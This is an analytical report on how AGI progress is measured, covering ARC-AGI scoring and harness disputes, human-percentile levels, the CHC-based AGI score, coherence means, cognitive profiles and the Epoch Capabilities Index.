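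| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| System with most of the answer built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last system's priors lower its score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing GD, since at most a tenth of the solution is left to find.

Nobody can compute H, for the reasons that apply to Legg and Hutter's K, so P, E and GD can't be computed either. The remaining terms, ω and θ, are choices. Chollet calls it "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge" and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. In practice, an examiner sets tasks that need only knowledge all people share, gives every test-taker the same few examples, and keeps the tasks secret from developers. If the priors are similar, differences in results reflect differences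 in learning.

### The two grid tests

Chollet built the first version of such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. The original rules allowed three attempts at each grid and gave no credit for a partly correct answer. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a set of expectations that infants seem to have about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The only human baseline was that at least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

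ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that combine several steps. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the series. Its paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the average human solving time as about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first test and 300 seconds in the second. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2, and the scored sets contain only puzzles that at least two of them solved.

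*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists 3.0 per cent as the best score on the second test as of 14 May 2025. OpenAI's o3 achieved that score, compared with 53.0 per cent on the first test. The foundation treated any score below 5 per cent as noise. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90 per cent on both tests, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first test and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

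ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, because a system that spends heavily on computing to solve a puzzle is inefficient in its use of money. Cost is easy to record, but Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information. A system that costs little to run may still be inefficient by that measure, because it may have already trained on millions of similar puzzles.

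The foundation suspects that this happened. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could repeatedly ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the ARC style, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC, yet it referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to the score. If the foundation is right, developers used training data to gain skill on a test meant to make that impossible.

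### How ARC-AGI-3 turns efficiency into a score

The third test, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency.

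There are 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models, and 55 that it keeps for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the grids.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on first contact. When the foundation says that humans solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person would finish them all.

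For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used, and takes the middle one as the baseline h (with an even number, the less efficient of the middle two). If a system completes the level in a actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the total. (The paper's text puts the maximum level score at 115 per cent, but its formula squares the limit, which gives 132.)

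The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32 per cent, although it finished four of the five levels. The final result is the average over all games.

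A score of 100 per cent therefore requires a system to finish every level of every game and, on average, use about as few actions as the median person who got through. This is stricter than matching a typical participant, because the baseline excludes people who got stuck. Someone who finished everything with 25 per cent more actions than the baseline would score 64 per cent. Scores are capped at 100 per cent, so a system that equals the baseline gets the same score as one that needs half the actions.

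The scoring rule counts only moves in the game, so a system can think for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score. The rule also does not count anything the system learned before the game began, so it approximates only E among the quantities in Chollet's formula. The test relies on novel games to control the priors.

The rule has already changed once. At launch, the baseline was set by the second-best of the ten people, with no credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper uses the easier baseline described above. The leading model also changed between the two versions, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37 per cent to Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent. A forecasting question about this test needs to specify which version of the rule applies.

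### Two scores for one model

Scores rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 within six months, though the last part of the rise depends on the harness.

| Date (2026) | System | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings, run by OpenAI | 38.3% |
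| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The foundation at first refused to report official scores for models using a harness built for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains why with a trial of a harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness. The designers' insight had evidently raised the first result but didn't transfer to the other game.

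The foundation also concluded from the trial that difficulty reading the grid isn't what limits models' performance. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the test depend mainly on perception rather than planning. If so, part of the early gap between people and machines came from giving models the games as numbers, which has little to do with learning efficiency.

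OpenAI objected to the official set-up on other grounds. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two general settings of its programming interface. One preserved the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised older material when the record grew too long. The official harness had thrown the reasoning away after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark were off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported them along with the cost. (The rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent is nearly fivefold, while OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two figures may not share all their conditions.)

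When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

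TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. For comparing models, the right figures are Astra's 62.7 and Sol's 7.8, both from that harness, but TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter contained no strategies for the games. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter gave Astra conditions closer to theirs in that respect. The Standard score depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is useful but different from learning quickly.

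Every ARC-AGI-3 score measures a model together with its harness, the software it needs to receive the grids and keep some record. A common harness suits a comparison of companies' models, while the best general-purpose one suits a forecast of what machines will be able to do. A question about whether any AI would pass 85 per cent by the end of September 2026 resolves yes with the adapter and no with the Standard harness.

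It may also change the date by which machines could do the task. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it, whereas the July model's official score was 30.2 per cent. A vendor's figure is weak evidence unless it comes from private games, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

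Astra compares less well with people on cost. Its 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and its 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What saturation shows

With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient even after they could finish the games. Blind search can't produce such results, because the scoring rule penalises it so heavily. The test's designers called Astra a step change, and the result is strong evidence that a machine can work out the rules and goal of an unexplained game from a small number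 of moves.

It is weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet's formula defines it, because efficiency in the formula also depends on priors. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Large models know far more than infants do, but only relevant knowledge counts, and how much of that they have depends on whether their training included similar games.

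Some indirect evidence suggests that it did for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and The Decoder reports that it improved on its predecessor far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning says the results are consistent with training on the genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Similar results for Astra would suggest that its score overstates how well it would learn a different kind of task.

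Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established whether success on his test predicts success elsewhere. The grid tests have since had one success as an indicator. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while models grew and were trained on more text, then jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That jump on one test is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that each further point on the test predicts a given gain in useful work.

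### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. To critics, this looks like the "AI effect", the writer Pamela McCorduck's term for people's habit of denying that a machine is thinking whenever it does something they had believed required thought.

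Chollet argued in 2019 that no single skill demonstrates intelligence except the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. This explains why playing chess well doesn't demonstrate intelligence, but it isn't a reason to dismiss success on ARC-AGI-3, which he designed to test that skill. So the ARC Prize Foundation argues instead that the test's range of tasks is too narrow, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world often lacks.

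The test's main limit is that beating it does not establish AGI, and the foundation had distinguished the two before the result. Its April paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on these games. The paper also calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" that would require new tests. Declining to call Astra AGI is consistent with these statements. But the paper also invited a stronger reading by saying that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

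The charge has more force against the tests that may come next. So far the series has followed the rule "easy for humans, hard for AI", with ordinary people as the standard. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, on which most people would score close to zero. Those abilities may well be the most worth forecasting, but failing such a test would not show that a machine falls short of the people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3.

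## Scores and profiles built on human cognitive abilities

The ARC-AGI games compare machines with people on one kind of task. Other researchers want to compare them across the whole range of human thinking, because people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. They have to decide which abilities to test, which people to use as the standard, and whether to combine the results into one number.

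### Levels set by human percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and is rated either narrow or general.

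| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems at this level in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
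| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Above the first level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. To be rated at a given level of general ability, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI.

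Percentiles suit a property without a natural unit, because they only rank a system among people.

Forecasters can't yet use the levels to resolve a forecast, though, because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must perform at a given level. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are also uneven. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means at least nine in ten. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, and said a good one would have to keep adding new tasks.

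The paper's original table lists language models twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks, so it is easy to misread where the framework places them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, incorrectly describes the framework as rating current systems "Competent" narrow AI and below any level of AGI.

Another objection, which Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who say the framework treats generality as all or nothing. A system that is Competent on 60 per cent of tasks may get the same rating as one that is Competent on 5 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), gives generality several levels. A forecaster who wants to see progress before the final threshold needs a scale with such levels.

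### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the levels lack. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and measures it with an AGI score from 0 to 100 per cent.

Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major individual intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed it by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and comprehension-knowledge, which is what they have learned.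 The top layer is a single general factor called g.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a standard list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones and use ten domains, each worth ten points.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
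| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four words, some of them nonsense, in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
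| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. It got full marks in every branch of mathematics tested, but none for remembering anything from one day to the next. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. GPT-5 did not improve on speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly.

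Hendrycks and colleagues define the AGI score through descriptions of tasks, and graders use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. In their view, a high mark on a named dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient for credit. This approach makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, and it lets graders reword a question to check whether the system still answers correctly. However, two careful graders can reach different totals, so a forecasting question about the AGI score should name the grader as well as the threshold.

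Hendrycks and colleagues also explain that the "well-educated adult" represented by a score of 100 per cent is someone highly proficient in every tested area, not just anyone with a college degree. Their sample questions include ones on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would get both wrong.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its scores for a frontier model from their table. The zero for memory storage therefore applies to GPT-5 in 2025 and may not apply to systems in autumn 2026.

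Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score 95 or more by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He made the forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay with the journalist Laura Hiscott, and has since written that newer models made him more confident in it. A straight line through the two published totals gives a similar date. The score rose 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate the remaining 38 points would take it to 95 some time in 2028.

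This agreement is weak support, because a straight line can be drawn through any two scores. Also, ten of the missing 43 points are for memory storage, where scores have so far stayed at zero. Progress there could come suddenly if somebody finds a method that works, or it could take much longer than progress on exam questions.

### How the total depends on the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight each domain at 10 per cent to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of GPT-5's three best domains (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) raises its total score from 57 to 66 per cent. Doubling the weight of memory storage, speed and working memory instead lowers it to 49 per cent.

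However, no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The weights also make no difference to a forecast about a score of 100, which requires full marks in all ten domains. They do matter for intermediate thresholds. With equal weights, a system can score 90 with a zero for long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia. To score 95, a system needs at least half marks in every domain, so Khoja's threshold is much better than 90.

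Changing how the scores are combined has a larger effect than changing the weights. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, so two extra points in mathematics make up for two missing points in memory. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57 per cent and its geometric mean is 0. The next table shows what happens if only its memory storage improves.

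| Memory storage, out of 10 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 2 | 59% | 52% |
| 5 | 62% | 57% |

The first point in memory storage adds 49 percentage points to the geometric mean, and the second adds only three. A forecaster who tracked this number would see it stay at zero for years and then jump, perhaps only because a different grader scored a memory test more generously. The geometric mean exaggerates the difference between having none of an ability and having a little of it, but the arithmetic mean barely changes when a system has a disabling weakness.

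### Penalising unevenness by degrees

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between the two means by using a whole family of them. The generalised mean of ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root of that average. With p = 1 it gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 50 on each of two abilities has a mean of 50 at every p, while one that scores 90 and 10 has a mean of 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1.

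Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. This doesn't lower the score of a system whose abilities are all equal, but it greatly lowers the score of an uneven one.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
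| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The total of 58 per cent for GPT-5 comes from an earlier set of domain scores and is one point above the current figure. At p = 0 the score is the geometric mean, which is zero for any profile containing a zero. Fourati gets 16 per cent because each zero is replaced with, in effect, a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down at negative powers. Using a thousandth instead would give 31, and a billionth would give 8. The 16 therefore depends mostly on the replacement value, and we can learn little about GPT-5 from it. The coherence measure is less sensitive to this choice, and falls only from 24 to about 22 if the zeros are kept.

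Fourati tests the idea on an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, where its score rises from 0 to 3 out of 10. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61 per cent, while the coherence measure more than doubles, to about 55 per cent by the same formula. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent and a coherence measure of about 38 per cent.

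To justify the penalty, Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and poor working memory limits how well a person can reason. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. But jagged profiles are evidence that machines differ from people in this respect. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term memory storage, so that weakness did not limit all its other abilities. It would limit a system that had to learn a company's habits over six months. The penalty for a weakness should depend on which tasks need the ability, but the formula does not include this.

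Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. These similarities are coincidental, because the scales are unrelated. The best systems have since passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but this does not mean that their abilities have become 90 per cent balanced.

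The result also depends on how finely abilities are divided. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is the sum of its scores on five skills, including a zero for adapting to an unstated rule. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of these five scores, the 70 per cent falls to 19 per cent with the original weights and to 5 per cent with equal weights. The scores for vision and hearing fall almost to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is optimistic. One could equally conclude that any penalty for zeros grows as examiners split abilities into smaller parts, because nearly every system, and nearly every person, has a zero somewhere.

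The method does not require human ability domains. Fourati also applied it to 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how evenly they performed across benchmarks. This supports using the method to check how uneven the scores behind a total are. Its own score is less suitable as the quantity to forecast, because a small gain in one neglected skill can outweigh changes in all the others.

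### A profile in place of a total

Hendrycks and colleagues publish a total score for convenience but advise reporting the profile with it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give no total in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Three contributors to Google DeepMind's levels of AGI also worked on this later framework, which replaces the levels' two settings for generality with ten cognitive faculties.

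Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several of these together. Speed counts for ten points in the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues do not treat it as a faculty and would measure it separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

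The paper criticises earlier benchmarks, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. In its own procedure, the AI system does a set of tasks that developers haven't seen and that an independent party has checked. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of ten cognitive faculties, the examiner calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

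The sample would be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The 2023 levels instead compare systems with skilled adults, which can give a very different result. If 5 per cent of adults can program, and a system programs better than a fifth of those who can, it outperforms 96 per cent of the representative sample. But it reaches only the 20th percentile of skilled adults, which is below the Competent level. A claim that machines have "passed the median human" could therefore be true for the representative sample but false for skilled adults.

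Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but well below half of people are above the median in all ten. The share would be only one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and it is higher because they are related. A machine at the 50th percentile in every faculty would therefore be unusually well-rounded by human standards. For the top of the scale, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

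The framework was still a plan when it appeared in March 2026, and the paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also expected many public benchmarks to be contaminated, meaning that models had trained on the answers.

The two frameworks differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a model's strengths to mask its weaknesses, such as pasting weeks of notes into its input to make up for missing long-term memory, or connecting it to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that a search engine turns a test of historical memory into a test of searching.

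The second approach is usually better for forecasting what systems achieve. An employee who writes everything down and never forgets a client's instructions has done the job. The warning about contortions still applies where the workaround fails, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An examiner can check this by testing systems on tasks of that length, without deciding what counts as real memory.

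Even with a profile, forecasters need to combine results, because a forecasting question needs a yes-or-no answer. The answer to "Will a system exceed the human median in all ten faculties by 2030?" depends on the lowest of the ten percentiles, which is the limit of Fourati's mean as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati sets this case aside because the number changes only when the weakest ability improves. The minimum is therefore a poor measure of yearly progress, but it is a good final threshold because strength in other faculties can't make up for a missing one. Forecasters can use it for that threshold and track progress with separate questions about each domain. The total score is most useful for comparing systems with similar profiles, and least useful when one of them has just filled its largest gap.

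### Generality without a reference population

All these measures use people as their standard. Researchers can also define generality for a single system, without comparing it to any population, by looking at how its successes are spread over easy and hard tasks.

To do this, an examiner puts tasks in order of difficulty, h, and plots the share that the system solves at each level. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. The examiner also finds H, the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, counting each level of difficulty equally. Then

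spread = √[Ψ × (2H − Ψ)]

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has an H of exactly half its capability, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three systems each solve half the range.

| System | Capability | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
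| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Unlike the AGI score, this measure separates capability from generality. An assistant that can do only simple tasks, but can do all of them, is completely general up to a low level of difficulty. A system that can prove theorems but can't remember a name until the next day is capable without being general. The measure also avoids having to decide how finely to divide the mind, because it uses each task's difficulty and ignores its domain.

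A population-free measure needs a scale of difficulty that covers tasks as different as proving a theorem and remembering a name. If difficulty is the share of people who fail a task, the measure depends on the human population again. If it is the number of steps or the amount of memory that a task needs, then multiplying two 50-digit numbers counts as hard, although a cheap computer does it instantly. DeepMind's percentiles require a large human sample but no theory of difficulty, and for now a sample is easier to get. The population-free measure has the advantage on tasks that no human can do, because human percentiles can't rank performance on them.

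### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test made for people assumes that a score means the same thing for the test-taker as it would for a person. Examiners ask a child to fill in the missing letter in "do_r" because a child who can't do it probably can't read. GPT-4 got no marks for this kind of task, yet it got full marks for writing and two out of three for reading comprehension. Models of this type receive text in chunks, not letter by letter, so the failure reflected the form of the input and was a poor guide to GPT-4's literacy. High scores can mislead too. A few lines of ordinary code can repeat a thousand digits in order, but this isn't evidence of a superb working memory.

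Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests might lack construct validity for computers, and said researchers should check the tests before using them. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and asks whether applying CHC theory to language models is a category error. It hypothesizes that conventional psychometric scores will have almost no correlation with how well the models perform, and that the mismatch will be worst for acquired knowledge.

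The charge of category error is too strong, because many of the tasks are worth testing without any theory behind them. A system that can't recall an address a user gave it that morning has failed at something she needed, whatever its internal workings. The ten domains do come from patterns in human scores, and we can't assume that machine abilities fall into the same ten groups. But the battery can still be read as a checklist of things educated people can do, and it is a good one because psychologists developed it over a century for other purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this in its favour, since a developer can't pass by picking the domains in which its own system excels.

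The same paper notes that the score covers many domains but does not require a system to apply its skills in unfamiliar conditions. A person who does well on twenty questions about planning will usually plan well elsewhere. Forecasters cannot assume this of a machine, so a forecast about anything beyond the test should include a check that the skill transfers. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for real work, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate the link. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AGI score does not directly predict automation. A system could reach 95 per cent and still be unable to do most jobs, because jobs also require specialised knowledge that the battery deliberately leaves out.

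## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case for one general score

The AGI score depends on ten domains and weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose by hand. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also gives each AI model a single number. The ECI uses the scores that models have already earned on dozens of benchmarks to infer how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

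### How the index joins separate benchmarks

A benchmark can't distinguish between strong models once it is saturated, or between weak models if it is too hard. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI points out that models improve so fast they spend little time in the middle range, where a benchmark can separate them. A single benchmark therefore can't show whether progress over many years is speeding up or slowing down.

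Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assign each AI model a capability, C. They assign each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, the other scores are as follows.

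| Capability minus difficulty | Predicted score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| +1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| +2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| +3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. A model that scores 27 per cent is therefore three units below one that scores 88 per cent. The step from 50 to 88 per cent takes two of those units, twice as much capability as the step from 27 to 50.

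On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model scores 27, 50 or 88 per cent when its capability is 0.5 below, equal to or 1 above the benchmark's difficulty. Such a benchmark separates similar models well, but it saturates soon, because a modest gain in capability takes a model from failing most of it to passing most of it. A benchmark with a low slope mixes easy and hard tasks and stays useful for longer.

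The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose every slope is 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model takes only this benchmark and scores 27 per cent, so its capability is −1. A middle model scores 88 per cent on it, so its capability is 2. The middle model also scores 27 per cent on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 3. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 per cent, so its capability is also 3, four units above the old model's. As with Wedgwood's clay scale, an error in the overlap, here the middle model's scores, shifts every estimate above it.

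Real scores never agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the numbers together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted 253 numbers to these scores by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because it would do little to link one benchmark to another.

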